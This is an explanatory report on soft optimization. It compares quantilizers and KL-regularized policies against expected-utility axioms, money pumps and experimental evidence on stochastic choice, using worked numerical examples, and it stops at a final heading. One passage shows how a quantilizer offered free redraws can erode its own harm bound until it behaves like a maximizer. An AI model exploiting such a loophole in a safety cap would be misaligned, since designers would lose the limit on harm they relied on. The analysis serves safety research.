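# Soft Optimization, Expected-Utility Coherence and the Rationality of Randomizing

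## The dispute and its basic terms

Soft optimization is a way of building agents that favour high-scoring options without always taking the highest-scoring one. In the forms discussed here, the agent draws its action at random from a distribution that favours high scores but stays close to behaviour its designers already trust. Developers of language models routinely use one such method, and AI safety researchers have proposed another to protect against badly specified goals. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether choosing this way can be rational. Most objections come from decision theory, the study of which preferences and choices are rational, and many replies come from game theory, the study of choice against other players.

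### Why an agent would choose at random

An artificial agent has to act on a score that someone can compute, such as the profit on a trading account or the rating that a second model gives to an answer. This score is called the *proxy reward*, written r. The designers usually want more than r measures, and what they want is harder to write down. *New paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety, gives the example of an agent whose task is to make money on the stock market and which ignores whether it causes a crash along the way. Profit is a decent guide to whether a trade is acceptable for most trades that a person might make, but it may be a terrible guide for the single most profitable trade available.

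The problem comes from selecting the action that r scores highest. Suppose r overrates some actions and underrates others about equally often. An action picked at random is then as likely to be overrated as underrated. But the top-ranked action owes its position partly to merit and partly to error, and the more actions the agent can compare, the more likely it is that a grossly overrated one ranks first. A more powerful search can therefore do more damage with the same flawed score.

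An agent told to stop once the result is good enough can still choose an extreme plan, because the threshold does not favour moderate plans over extreme ones. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of a machine that has to paint one car pink and may adopt any plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success. A plan that uses a tin of paint qualifies, but so does one that commandeers enormous resources to raise the chance to 0.99999999.

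A policy, in this literature, is a rule that gives each available action a probability. A soft policy is defined partly by a *reference policy*, π0, which describes ordinary behaviour and which the designers trust. For example, π0 might record how often people in the same position choose each action. Designers can trust π0 even if some of its actions are harmful, as long as they believe those actions are rare enough for the average result to be tolerable. The bizarre plan for the pink car would have a minute probability under π0, so a policy that departs from π0 only to a limited degree will seldom choose it. Staying close to π0 usually requires randomizing, because an agent that settles on one action gives it probability 1, which is a large departure unless π0 already gave that action a probability near 1.

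### The KL-regularized policy

To limit a departure one has to measure it. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, of a policy π from the reference policy:

KL(π ‖ π0) = Σ π(a) · log( π(a) / π0(a) )

To calculate the divergence, one divides each action's probability under π by its probability under π0, takes the natural logarithm, and averages the results using the probabilities under π as weights. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree. It grows as π puts weight on actions that are rare under π0, and it is infinite if π ever takes an action that π0 never takes.

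The *KL-regularized policy* is the distribution that maximizes expected proxy reward minus 1/β times this divergence, where β is a positive number that the designers choose. It has an explicit form:

π(a) = π0(a) · exp(β r(a)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of π0(a) · exp(β r(a)) over all actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each action's starting weight is its reference probability, and this is multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the action's reward. *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega and Lee, 2018) uses this notation and describes how the agent falls back on π0 as β approaches zero and becomes a plain maximizer as β grows without limit. Papers on language models usually use the inverse of this coefficient. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026), for example, β multiplies the divergence, so setting it to zero removes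 the penalty for departing from the reference policy.

The method is older than today's language models. Ortega and Lee trace it to stochastic control, the steering of systems subject to random disturbances, where researchers were inspired by statistical mechanics. They also note its later use in robot learning. Developers now use it to fine-tune language models, where an "action" is a whole response to a prompt. They train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the language model to score well on it. Without restraint, the language model can collapse onto a narrow set of high-scoring outputs. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) cites work by Jaques and colleagues in 2017 and 2019 as earlier uses of the KL penalty on language models, under the names "conservative fine-tuning" and "KL-control". According to *RL-finetuning LLMs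 from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025), the reference policy is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which it learns from example answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a statistical reason for staying near this policy: the reward model was trained on responses in that region, and its scores are less reliable elsewhere.

### The quantilizer

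Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, introduced the *quantilizer* in a paper for a 2016 workshop on AI and ethics. The designers pick a fraction q. The agent ranks the actions by proxy reward and keeps them from the top down until their total probability under the reference policy π0 reaches q. If the last action overshoots q, only the part of its probability that fits counts. The agent then draws one of the kept actions at random, each with its counted probability divided by q. The "top 10%" is therefore a tenth of the reference policy's probability, not necessarily a tenth of the actions.

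A quantilizer ignores differences in score among actions within the top fraction, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under π0. If actions cause harm that r leaves out, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of following π0. MIRI gives this bound as ten times for the top 10% and a hundred times for the top 1%. Ryan Carey's post *When to use quantilization* restates a related result, that no other policy achieves a higher expected proxy reward under the same bound.

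The strength of the guarantee depends on the reference policy. If following π0 already has a high expected cost, a bound of ten times that cost offers little protection. Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

### Three actions

The rest of this report uses a small example in which an agent can take action A, B or C. Action A has the highest proxy reward and is rare under the reference policy, a combination that should worry a cautious designer. In the table, the KL-regularized policy uses β = 1 and the quantilizer uses q = 0.5.

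| Action | Proxy reward | Reference policy | Maximizer | KL-regularized policy | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.541 | 0.8 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.092 | 0 |

For the KL-regularized policy, the weights are 0.1 · e³ ≈ 2.01 for A, 0.4 · e² ≈ 2.96 for B and 0.5 for C. Dividing each weight by their sum, 5.46, gives the probabilities in the table, which add up to slightly more than 1 because of rounding. Raising β to 3 would increase A's probability to about 0.83. A and B together have exactly half of the reference probability, so the quantilizer doubles the probability of each and gives C a probability of zero.

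The two soft policies have almost the same expected proxy reward, 2.18 for the KL-regularized policy and 2.2 for the quantilizer, compared with 1.1 for the reference policy π0 and 3 for the maximizer. But they depart from π0 in different ways. The KL-regularized policy is the more conservative of the two as measured by KL divergence, which is 0.49 for it, 0.69 for the quantilizer and 2.30 for the maximizer. It nevertheless takes A nearly twice as often as the quantilizer does.

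Whether this matters depends on where the errors in r are. Suppose that A does 50 units of harm that r does not include, and that B and C are harmless. The expected harm is then 5 for the reference policy, 10 for the quantilizer, 18.4 for the KL-regularized policy and 50 for the maximizer. The quantilizer's figure equals its upper bound, which is twice the reference policy's. If A is instead as good as r indicates, the maximizer's choice is best and both soft policies give up reward without preventing any harm.

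### Lotteries and the axioms of expected utility

In decision theory, a *lottery* is any option whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. A train journey with a 5% chance of delay is a lottery, and so is a sure thing, which has only one possible outcome. The *utility* of an outcome O, written u(O), is a number that measures how desirable O is to the agent. The *expected utility* of a lottery is the sum of the utilities of its outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. According to expected utility theory, the agent should prefer whichever lottery has the higher expected utility.

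The best-known justification for using that sum, rather than weighing chances some other way, is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It requires the agent's preferences between lotteries to meet four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out as follows.

*Completeness* means that the agent can compare any two lotteries, judging at least one to be at least as good as the other.

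*Transitivity* means that if Y is at least as good as X, and Z is at least as good as Y, then Z is at least as good as X.

*Continuity* is the condition that if Y ranks between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y. It implies that even a terrible outcome can be worth risking if its probability is low enough. Many people find this too strong when the outcome is death, but the same people accept a small risk of death for a small gain when they step into a road to pick up a banknote.

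*Independence* requires that if Y is at least as good as X, then for any lottery Z and any probability p, the lottery that yields Y with probability p and Z otherwise is at least as good as one that yields X with probability p and Z otherwise.

Most of the dispute is about the independence axiom, which a simple example can illustrate. Someone prefers a concert ticket to a theatre ticket. A friend offers to flip a coin and give them an umbrella on tails or one of the two tickets on heads, but they must choose the ticket in advance. Independence requires them to choose the concert ticket, because the choice makes no difference on tails and gets them the ticket they prefer on heads. The umbrella is common to both options, so it should not affect the comparison.

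According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. The function is unique except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, like a temperature scale.

Stefánsson, in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, adds an axiom that often goes unmentioned, the *reduction of compound lotteries*. It says that two lotteries are equally good if they give the same final probabilities to the same outcomes, however many stages of chance each involves. For example, a bet on three heads in a row from a fair coin is as good as a bet, for the same prize, on drawing the one yellow ball from an urn of eight. The axiom matters for soft policies because the agent's own random choice is a stage of chance that comes before any chance in the world. Under reduction, the two stages merge into one lottery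 over outcomes, so the agent cannot value randomizing in itself.

Under these assumptions, an agent may toss a coin between two equally good options, but it gains nothing by doing so. The expected utility of a mixture is a weighted average of the expected utilities of its parts, so it can't exceed the expected utility of the best part. Expected utility theory therefore rules out strictly preferring a mixture of two lotteries to both of them (Adeney 2026, *Motivating Mixtures*).

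Game theorists have their own terms for the same contrast. A *pure strategy* is one definite action or, in a longer game, a definite plan that covers every situation that could arise. A *mixed strategy* is a deliberate random draw among pure strategies. For a footballer taking a penalty, shooting left is a pure strategy, and shooting left with probability one half and right otherwise is a mixed one. In the three-action example, the maximizer plays a pure strategy and both soft policies play mixed ones.

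### The charge and the reply

Critics of soft policies start from the averaging argument. If proxy reward is what the agent values, it does worse by its own standards whenever it draws B or C. If it strictly prefers the mixture, it must be ranking distributions by some nonlinear function that violates the axioms of expected utility. An agent able to inspect and rewrite itself would then have a reason to remove the random draw. The LessWrong post *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* describes this as the standard objection to every design of this kind, then disputes it.

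Defenders reply that the averaging argument assumes that the world does not respond to how the agent chooses. Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, describes a game of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who learns the player's probabilities before moving. The player does best by choosing each move with equal probability. Ortega and Lee prove that a KL-regularized policy is optimal play against a similar imagined adversary, who sees the policy and then attaches penalties to its actions. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* presents quantilizers as the best response to a proxy reward whose errors fall wherever they would hurt the agent most.

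## What soft policies maximize and which axioms they break

The averaging argument against randomizing has a short proof. Let p be any probability distribution over the available actions, E_p[r] its expected proxy reward, and r* the reward of the best action. The gap between the best action and the mixture is

r* − E_p[r] = Σ p(a) · (r* − r(a))

Every term on the right is zero or positive, because no action has a reward above r*. A mixture therefore can't have a higher expected reward than the best action, and it can match it only if every term is zero, which means every action the agent might draw has reward r*. In the three-action example, the quantilizer takes B with probability 0.8, and B's reward is 1 below A's, so the quantilizer's expected reward is 0.8 below the maximizer's.

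*Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* presents this result as a formal proposition that also covers infinite sets of options, and adds that usually only one option is optimal.

Icard shows that the argument holds under a weaker assumption than expected utility. It is enough that the function assigning values to distributions is convex, meaning that a mixture is never worth more than the weighted average of the values of its parts. The best single action is then at least as good as every mixture. Expected utility is the borderline case, in which a mixture is worth exactly that average. Anyone who thinks that randomizing can be strictly better must therefore value distributions in some non-convex way, deny that the agent can assign probabilities to the states of the world, or deny that those states are causally independent of how the agent chooses.

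Icard's opening example is a driver who reaches a stop sign at an empty junction and wonders whether a patrol officer is watching. Suppose the driver loses 1 unit of utility in time and fuel by stopping, loses 50 if fined, and faces a 1% chance that an officer is there. The expected loss is then 0.5 from driving through and 0.75 from tossing a coin to decide. Tossing a coin could help only if the officer's presence depended on how the driver chose, or if the driver could not assign it a probability.

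### The objective behind the KL-regularized policy

A KL-regularized agent escapes this result because it does not maximize expected proxy reward. It ranks distributions by

V(p) = E_p[r] − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ π0)

The policy's exponential form follows from this objective by ordinary calculus. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so the agent can raise one only by lowering another. At the best distribution, moving a sliver of probability from one action to another must leave V unchanged. The derivative of V with respect to p(a) must therefore equal the same constant λ for every action:

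r(a) − (1/β) · [log(p(a)/π0(a)) + 1] = λ

Solving for p(a) gives π0(a) · exp(β r(a)) times a factor that is the same for all actions. That factor has to be 1/Z for the probabilities to add up to 1, and the result is the KL-regularized policy, π. Putting π back into the objective gives a useful identity:

V(p) = (1/β) · log Z − (1/β) · KL(p ‖ π)

The divergence of p from π is zero when p equals π and positive otherwise, so π is the only maximizer. Its score is (1/β) · log Z, and every other distribution scores lower by its divergence from π divided by β. Ortega and Lee point out that the maximum score approaches the reference policy's average reward as β goes to zero, and the highest available reward as β grows. In the three-action example those limits are 1.1 and 3, and the maximum score at β = 1 is 1.698.

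| Distribution | Expected proxy reward | Divergence from π0 | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | 3 | 2.303 | 0.697 |
| B for certain | 2 | 0.916 | 1.084 |
| C for certain | 0 | 0.693 | −0.693 |
| 40% A, 60% B | 2.4 | 0.798 | 1.602 |
| Quantilizer (q = 0.5) | 2.2 | 0.693 | 1.507 |
| KL-regularized policy | 2.185 | 0.486 | 1.698 |

All three mixtures in the table score higher than any single action because V is strictly *concave*, meaning that a mixture of two different distributions always scores more than the weighted average of their scores. V is concave because its second derivative with respect to p(a), −1/(β p(a)), is always negative, so each further bit of probability on an action adds less to V than the one before.

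Rearranging the objective shows where the extra value comes from. Write v(a) for the score of taking action a for certain, which is r(a) + (1/β) · log π0(a). Then

V(p) = Σ p(a) · v(a) + (1/β) · H(p)

where H(p) = −Σ p(a) · log p(a) is the *entropy* of the distribution, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The sum is an ordinary expected utility, with v as the utility function, and on its own it would never favour a mixture. Entropy is zero for a single action and positive for any mixture. In the case of 40% A and 60% B, the average of the two scores is 0.929 and the entropy is 0.673, which together make 1.602.

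The agent therefore prefers to randomize only because it receives a bonus for entropy. With n actions the bonus is at most (1/β) · log n, so an agent with three actions and β = 100 gains no more than 0.011. But for a language model n is the number of possible responses, which grows exponentially with response length, so the bonus can be large even when β is high.

Expected utility can accommodate the caution in a KL-regularized policy, but not its randomness. Suppose we treat v, rather than r, as what the agent values. An agent that maximized the expected value of v would penalize unusual actions and be more cautious than a maximizer of r, but it would choose B every time.

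Ortega and Lee remark that one can always construct an objective for which a given policy is optimal. The fact that a soft policy maximizes something is therefore little support for it, and the case for the policy has to rest on reasons for caring about V.

### Where independence fails

The KL-regularized agent's ranking of distributions over actions satisfies most of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. V assigns every distribution a number, so the ranking is complete and transitive. It is also continuous as long as the reference policy gives every action nonzero probability.

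Continuity fails if there is an action D that π0 never takes. Any mixture containing D then scores minus infinity, however small D's share. B is better than C and C is better than D, but no mixture of B and D is exactly as good as C. The agent will not risk D at any odds. Some designers might want this for a few actions, but most would not want it for every action missing from their data.

Independence fails even without such an action. The agent prefers B to A, by 1.084 to 0.697. Mixing each option with B, with a 40% chance of the original option and a 60% chance of B, leaves B unchanged and turns A into a lottery of 40% A and 60% B. Independence requires the agent to still prefer B, but the agent prefers the mixture, by 1.602 to 1.084.

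In the earlier example of the concert and theatre tickets, this is someone who strictly prefers the concert to the theatre but would rather have a lottery between the two than a guaranteed concert, because they value the draw itself.

The reversal depends on what else is in the mixture. If the common lottery is A instead of B, the agent keeps its preference, since 60% A and 40% B scores 1.525 and A alone scores 0.697. Whichever lottery it is certain to get, the agent prefers to mix in some of the other. Under expected utility, an extra percentage point of A would have the same value in both cases. Coherence arguments try to show that such reversals can lead to losses for the agent.

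### The quantilizer as a capped maximizer

A quantilizer has no entropy bonus. It maximizes plain expected proxy reward, subject to a cap on the probability of each action:

maximize Σ p(a) · r(a), with p(a) ≤ π0(a)/q for every action

Suppose a distribution respects the cap but gives some probability to a lower-ranked action while a higher-ranked one is still below its cap. Moving probability from the lower to the higher raises the expected reward. So the best distribution fills the highest-ranked action up to its cap, then the next, until the probabilities sum to 1, which is what a quantilizer does. In the three-action example with q = 0.5, the caps are 0.2 for A, 0.8 for B and 1 for C, so filling A and then B uses up all the probability.

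The averaging argument in its usual form does not apply to this agent, because the agent cannot choose the best component of the mixture. Taking either A or B with certainty would exceed its cap. C is the only action it may take with certainty, and C is the worst of the three. The quantilizer ranks the permitted distributions by expected reward, as expected-utility theory recommends.

One could also build the cap into the agent's preferences by giving any distribution that exceeds it a score of minus infinity. Independence then fails much as it did for the KL-regularized policy. C for certain scores 0 and A for certain scores minus infinity, so the agent prefers C to A. If each option is mixed with an 80% chance of C, the preference reverses, because C mixed with C is still C and scores 0, while 20% A and 80% C respects the cap and scores 0.6.

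Whether a quantilizer violates the axiom depends on whether the cap limits what the agent can do or describes what it wants. A hardware limit is clearly a constraint. A line of code that the agent could delete is harder to classify, because an agent that leaves the line in place acts as if it wants the cap.

Even if the cap is a pure constraint, it has odd effects when the set of options, which economists call the *menu*, changes. Suppose an agent can choose a or b, with proxy rewards of 2 and 1, the reference policy is uniform, and q is one half. Option a makes up the top half by itself, so the quantilizer always takes it. With a third option c, whose reward is 0, each option has a reference probability of one third, and the top half consists of all of a's probability and half of b's. Adding c therefore raises the probability of choosing b from zero to one third, even though c is worse than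 both other options and the agent never takes it.

| Option | Quantilizer, a and b only | Quantilizer, c added | KL-regularized (β = 1), a and b only | KL-regularized (β = 1), c added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.667 | 0.731 | 0.665 |
| b | 0 | 0.333 | 0.269 | 0.245 |
| c | – | 0 | – | 0.090 |

Under the KL-regularized policy, by contrast, adding c lowers the probabilities of a and b in the same proportion, so a remains 2.72 times as likely as b. This ratio depends only on the rewards of a and b and the ratio of their reference probabilities, so it stays the same as long as adding c doesn't change those.

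The size of the quantilizer's shift depends on the reference policy. If c has a reference probability of ε, and a and b share the rest equally, then b's probability rises from zero to ε. A uniform reference policy makes ε one third only because there are now three options. A reference policy based on how often people choose each action would give a rarely chosen option a small ε, and the quantilizer's behaviour would barely change.

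A defender can add that the quantilizer was choosing from a different set of distributions each time. With two options, the cap allowed it to choose a with certainty, but with three, it allows a probability of at most two thirds. The agent therefore lost its preferred distribution and took the best one left. An engineer, who adds actions to a system, would more naturally say that adding c made the agent choose b more often, and may not expect a useless action to have any effect.

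### Preferences about actions, not outcomes

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is about preferences between lotteries over outcomes, but so far V has ranked lotteries over actions. The difference matters because V depends on which action brings about an outcome and on how common that action is under π0.

Suppose a language model can give answer B in two wordings with the same meaning. Each wording has a proxy reward of 2 and a reference probability of 0.2, half of B's original 0.4. Using the same wording every time scores 0.391. Tossing a fair coin between the wordings scores 1.084, the same as B scored before the split. The reader learns the same thing either way, so the two policies produce the same lottery over outcomes, and a preference over outcomes must rank them equally. By ranking them differently, the agent also breaks the reduction of compound lotteries, which says that only the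 final chances of each outcome matter.

The same dependence on actions explains why the agent prefers B to A. If proxy reward is all that matters about an outcome, the agent is turning down a certain reward of 3 for a certain reward of 2. This choice involves no uncertainty, so violating independence can't be the only problem.

Soft policies also face a more serious charge than the usual one, which is that they can choose dominated lotteries. One lottery *dominates* another (economists call this first-order stochastic dominance) if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of reward and a better chance of reaching some. When each action yields its reward for certain, choosing A for certain dominates every other distribution in the three-action example, including both soft policies. Many theories that give up independence still forbid choosing a dominated lottery, so a soft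 policy would violate them too if only r mattered.

One reply is to describe the outcomes more finely. An answer in an unusual wording could count as a different outcome from the same answer in a common wording, and the agent might care about the difference. That can justify the term log π0(a), which is fixed for each action. It can't justify the entropy bonus, because the value of taking A would still depend on the probability with which the agent had drawn it. To justify the bonus, the outcomes would have to include the policy itself, such as "A happens after a draw in which it had a 37% chance". With outcomes that fine, almost any behaviour satisfies the axioms, so we learn little from the fact that an agent satisfies them.

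A better reply is that r is only a proxy, so dominance in proxy reward does not imply dominance in what the designers value. But anyone who gives this reply can no longer claim that the soft policy is a rational way to pursue r, and must also explain what errors in r would make randomizing better than taking the best single action.

### People who randomize on purpose

Economists' models of agents that randomize deliberately show how much of ordinary rationality an agent can keep without independence. In an early paper, *Stochastic choice functions generated from deterministic preferences over lotteries* (1985), Machina proposed that a person with stable preferences may give different answers to the same question because they prefer a mixture of the options. Economists call such preferences convex, although the function that represents them curves the opposite way from Icard's convex functions.

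Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, looked for this behaviour in 80 students. The students chose between pairs of lotteries whose payoffs depended on the roll of a four-sided die. In one part of the experiment, they answered each of seven questions three times in a row, and they knew in advance that the questions would repeat. Only one randomly selected round from the main parts counted for payment, so they had no reason to diversify their choices. Even so, 71% changed their answer at least once.

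Participants switched between lotteries almost entirely on questions where neither lottery was clearly better. In one, the first lottery paid 38 tokens on three faces of a four-sided die and 77 on the fourth, while the second paid 16 on two faces and 94 on the other two. Most of those who switched said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, often to hedge.

In another part of the experiment, the students could pay one token, worth five cents, to let a simulated coin choose for them, and 29% did so at least once. This is harder to reconcile with expected utility than switching is. Indifference could explain accepting a free toss, but an indifferent student who pays for one ends up with less than either lottery was worth.

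Later work suggests that a strict preference for mixing is real but uncommon. In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) offered 221 people a costly coin flip. They took it 4.5% of the time, and 165 of them never took it. The paper argues that much switching is noise, which affects choices most when two options are nearly equal in value. Adeney had 900 participants build a mixture of two lotteries, then divide the weight between that mixture and one of the original lotteries. A person who truly preferred the mixture should have put all the weight on it. Fewer than 15% of the observations fitted that pattern, and about 75% fitted noisy choice.

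### Where soft policies fit among the economic models

Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, study a family of choice rules that includes the KL-regularized policy. Their agent picks the probabilities that maximize

Σ [ u(a) · p(a) − c(p(a)) ]

where u is a utility function and c is a cost that rises ever more steeply as an action's probability grows. If the cost is (1/β) · p(a) · log p(a), the total is expected utility plus the entropy bonus. Setting u(a) equal to v(a), the score of taking a for certain, turns it into the KL objective. Economists know the resulting rule as logit choice, and its best-known property is the one in the menu example: the ratio between the probabilities of two options stays the same whatever else is on the menu.

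Fudenberg and colleagues also identify the patterns of choice that such an agent must show. If it takes a more often than b from one menu, it does so from every menu that contains both. Adding an option can never make an existing one more likely, a condition called *Regularity*. The KL-regularized policy therefore has a consistency that an observer could test without knowing r, β or π0. The quantilizer violates Regularity, since adding c made b more likely.

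The family doesn't specify why the agent would want to spread its probability across options. Fudenberg and colleagues suggest that the agent may like randomizing, that choosing carefully may take effort, or that the agent may be unsure of its own utility and want protection against a hostile Nature.

*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2018) stays closer to Machina's idea. Its agent cares only about the final lottery over outcomes, never chooses a dominated lottery, and randomizes when it prefers a mixture to any single option. For example, the agent might maximize the product of two expected utilities.

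Suppose a town council judges a lottery over building plans by multiplying its expected score for jobs by its expected score for housing. Plan P scores 4 for jobs and 1 for housing, and plan Q scores 1 and 4, so each is worth 4 by itself. A fair coin toss between them has an expected score of 2.5 on both counts and is worth 6.25. A compromise plan that scores 2.4 on both is worth 5.76, so the council tosses the coin. If Q is no longer available, the council's best lottery picks the compromise with a probability of about 0.89 and P with a probability of about 0.11, down from 0.5 when Q was available.

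The council violates Regularity, because putting Q back on the menu would make it more likely to choose P. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, given continuous preferences, any agent in their model that randomizes for reasons other than indifference must violate Regularity somewhere. Options that hedge each other are worth more together than apart, so the value of each depends on whether the other is available.

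Neither soft policy belongs in this class. The KL-regularized policy never violates Regularity, so it could match the model only if it randomized between options it found equally good. But it gives C a 9% chance, although A is better for certain. The quantilizer does violate Regularity, but in a way the model rules out. Q mattered to the council because the council had a use for it. Option c was useless but still changed the quantilizer's behaviour. An agent that cared only about outcomes would have ignored it.

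## What the violations cost an agent

A *coherence argument* is meant to show that an agent that violates an axiom of expected utility will sometimes choose an option that is worse by the agent's own standards. The usual method is a *money pump*, a series of trades that leaves the agent paying for something it could have kept for free. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) begins with a job candidate who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each switch to a preferred contract. After three switches, the candidate is back to the original contract and $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

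That pump exploits cyclic preferences, which the KL-regularized agent doesn't have because V assigns every distribution a number. A pump that exploits violations of independence has to use chance instead. The agent accepts a mixture of distributions, a coin flip selects one of them, and the agent may value that one less than the mixture.

### The argument against violating independence

The KL-regularized agent in the three-action example prefers B to A, but it also prefers a lottery of 40% A and 60% B to B for certain. Gustafsson's case against preferences of this kind has five main premises:

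1. If the agent prefers one option to another, it will pay at least a small amount to get it.
2. When the agent chooses, it considers only what it can still reach, and ignores what might have happened if an earlier coin had landed differently.
3. The agent foresees its own later choices.
4. It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
5. If an agent's preferences would force it to do that in any possible situation, those preferences are irrational, however unlikely the situation is.

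Suppose the agent holds the lottery, which scores 1.602. Before the lottery is settled, a trader asks for a fee of 0.1 units of reward to go away. If the agent refuses and the lottery yields A, the trader will offer to swap A for B for free. The agent knows in advance that it would accept, since B scores 1.084 and A only 0.697. Refusing to pay therefore amounts to choosing B for certain, at 1.084, while paying secures the lottery at a net score of 1.502. So the agent pays, and it would have paid any fee up to 0.518. It could have kept the same lottery for free by turning down both offers, so it ends up 0.1 worse off whichever action the lottery yields.

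Gustafsson defends the fifth premise by arguing that whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on the situations they happen to face. The second premise, which he calls *decision-tree separability*, is more controversial, and most of the replies below reject it.

Gustafsson argues in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* that some versions of the independence axiom require more assumptions to defend than others. The weakest version forbids only outright reversals, in which an agent prefers X to Y but prefers a mixture containing Y to the same mixture with X in place of Y. This version is the easiest to defend, and the KL-regularized agent violates it. A defender of soft policies therefore gains little by criticizing the arguments for stronger versions.

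### Why a taste for mixtures is especially costly

An agent can violate independence without ever preferring a mixture to both of its parts. Green (1987), in *"Making Book Against Oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, shows that this distinction matters a great deal. He imagines an outsider who knows a person's preferences, can split a lottery into stages, and can offer exchanges between stages. The person accepts any exchange for something they rank at least as high as what they hold. Green assumes that the person's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that they always prefer a better chance of more money.

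Under those assumptions, someone who satisfies independence never ends up with a distribution of money that is dominated by the one they started with. For anyone who violates it, there is some uncertain starting position from which the outsider can profit without risk, provided the outsider can observe how that uncertainty turns out. But many people start with a fixed sum, and the outsider can then lead them to a dominated result only if they rank some mixture above both of its parts. Economists call preferences *quasi-convex* if no mixture is ranked above both of its parts.

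The proof shows how to construct the trade. Suppose someone values each of two lotteries at £90 but values a coin toss between them at £100. The outsider sells the person the coin toss for £100. Once the coin has landed, the person holds one of the two lotteries, and the outsider buys it back for £90. The person has willingly accepted both exchanges and is £10 poorer whichever way the coin fell.

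Green concludes that the result is a strong argument for quasi-convex preferences and only a qualified one for independence. The strong argument counts against the KL-regularized agent, whose strictly concave V makes it favour mixtures. Other agents that violate independence may never be in the kind of uncertain position that makes them vulnerable, but the KL-regularized agent is vulnerable even when it starts with a sure thing.

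Green's result doesn't apply directly to V, because his people rank lotteries over money and always want more of it, whereas V ranks distributions over actions and prefers B to A despite A's higher reward. But the recipe still works if a fee reduces the agent's score. Suppose the agent holds B for certain and pays 0.5 to exchange it for a lottery of 40% A and 60% B. If the lottery yields A, the agent pays another 0.3 to swap back to B. Both payments are below the most it would pay, 0.518 for the first exchange and 0.387 for the second. The agent ends up with B, which it had at the start, after paying either 0.5 or 0.8.

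An agent with foresight would turn down the first of these exchanges because it would foresee ending up with B anyway. Gustafsson's pump therefore charges its fee at the start, when foresight gives the agent a reason to pay.

### The price of a redraw

A soft agent doesn't need to meet a trader with a specially designed lottery, since its own policy already involves a random draw. Suppose that the KL-regularized agent has drawn an action but not yet carried it out, and someone offers to discard the action and let the agent draw again. If the agent evaluates its position afresh, it compares the drawn action for certain, which scores v(a), with a new draw from π, which scores V(π). The most it would pay for the redraw is the difference:

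V(π) − v(a) = (1/β) · log Z − r(a) − (1/β) · log π0(a) = −(1/β) · log π(a)

The last step follows from the policy's formula, which implies that log π(a) = log π0(a) + β r(a) − log Z. As long as no action has probability 1, the price is positive for every action the agent might draw.

| Action drawn | Probability | Score if kept | Price of a redraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.368 | 0.697 | 1.001 |
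| B | 0.541 | 1.084 | 0.614 |
| C | 0.092 | −0.693 | 2.391 |

The agent would pay to discard even A, the action with the highest reward. It would pay most to discard whichever action it was least likely to draw. Averaging the prices, with the policy's own probabilities as weights, gives

−(1/β) · Σ π(a) · log π(a) = (1/β) · H(π)

which is the policy's entropy divided by β, or 0.919 in the example. This is the entropy bonus that made the agent want to randomize in the first place. The agent has the bonus while its probability is spread over several actions, loses it when the draw settles on one, and will pay to get it back.

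Raising β to 3 reduces the average price to 0.151, because the agent gives reward more weight and its policy is less random. As β approaches zero, the price grows without limit. Like the bonus, the price can be large for a language model even when β is high.

If a seller charges a flat 0.6 per redraw, the agent will always accept, because it would pay up to 0.614 to discard even B. After two redraws, the agent's expected proxy reward net of fees is 0.985, below the 1.1 it would get by following the reference policy. After four, it is −0.215, and the agent would have done better to choose C, the worst action, at the start.

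The agent may get lucky, since a redraw that replaces C with A gains 3 units of reward, more than the highest fee the agent would accept. The loss is certain only in the sense that the agent ends up with the same probabilities of A, B and C as before, minus the fees. This meets Gustafsson's definition of the loss, which compares whole probability distributions.

The pump works only if fees count as lost reward, the agent is offered redraws, and it re-evaluates after each draw as though nothing had come before. An agent that re-evaluates this way will keep redrawing and never act if redraws are free or it ignores the fees.

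A quantilizer can instead gain proxy reward by redrawing its action, but its designers then lose the limit on expected harm that they wanted. Suppose it applies its cap to each draw separately and decides whether to keep an action by looking at proxy reward alone. With q = 0.5, it keeps A, whose reward is 3, but would give up as much as 0.2 in reward to replace B, whose reward is 2, with a new draw whose expected reward is 2.2. One free redraw raises the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.36. If A does 50 units of unmeasured harm, as in the earlier example, the expected harm rises from 10 to 18, although the quantilizer was supposed to keep it to 10. With unlimited free redraws, the agent keeps redrawing until it gets A, the action a maximizer would choose.

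The designers can prevent this by applying the cap to the whole procedure, including redraws. They should not write the cap into the agent's preferences and let it re-evaluate after each draw. Once the agent has drawn A or B, it has that option for certain, which exceeds the cap and scores minus infinity, so it would pay any fee to draw again.

### Sticking to the draw

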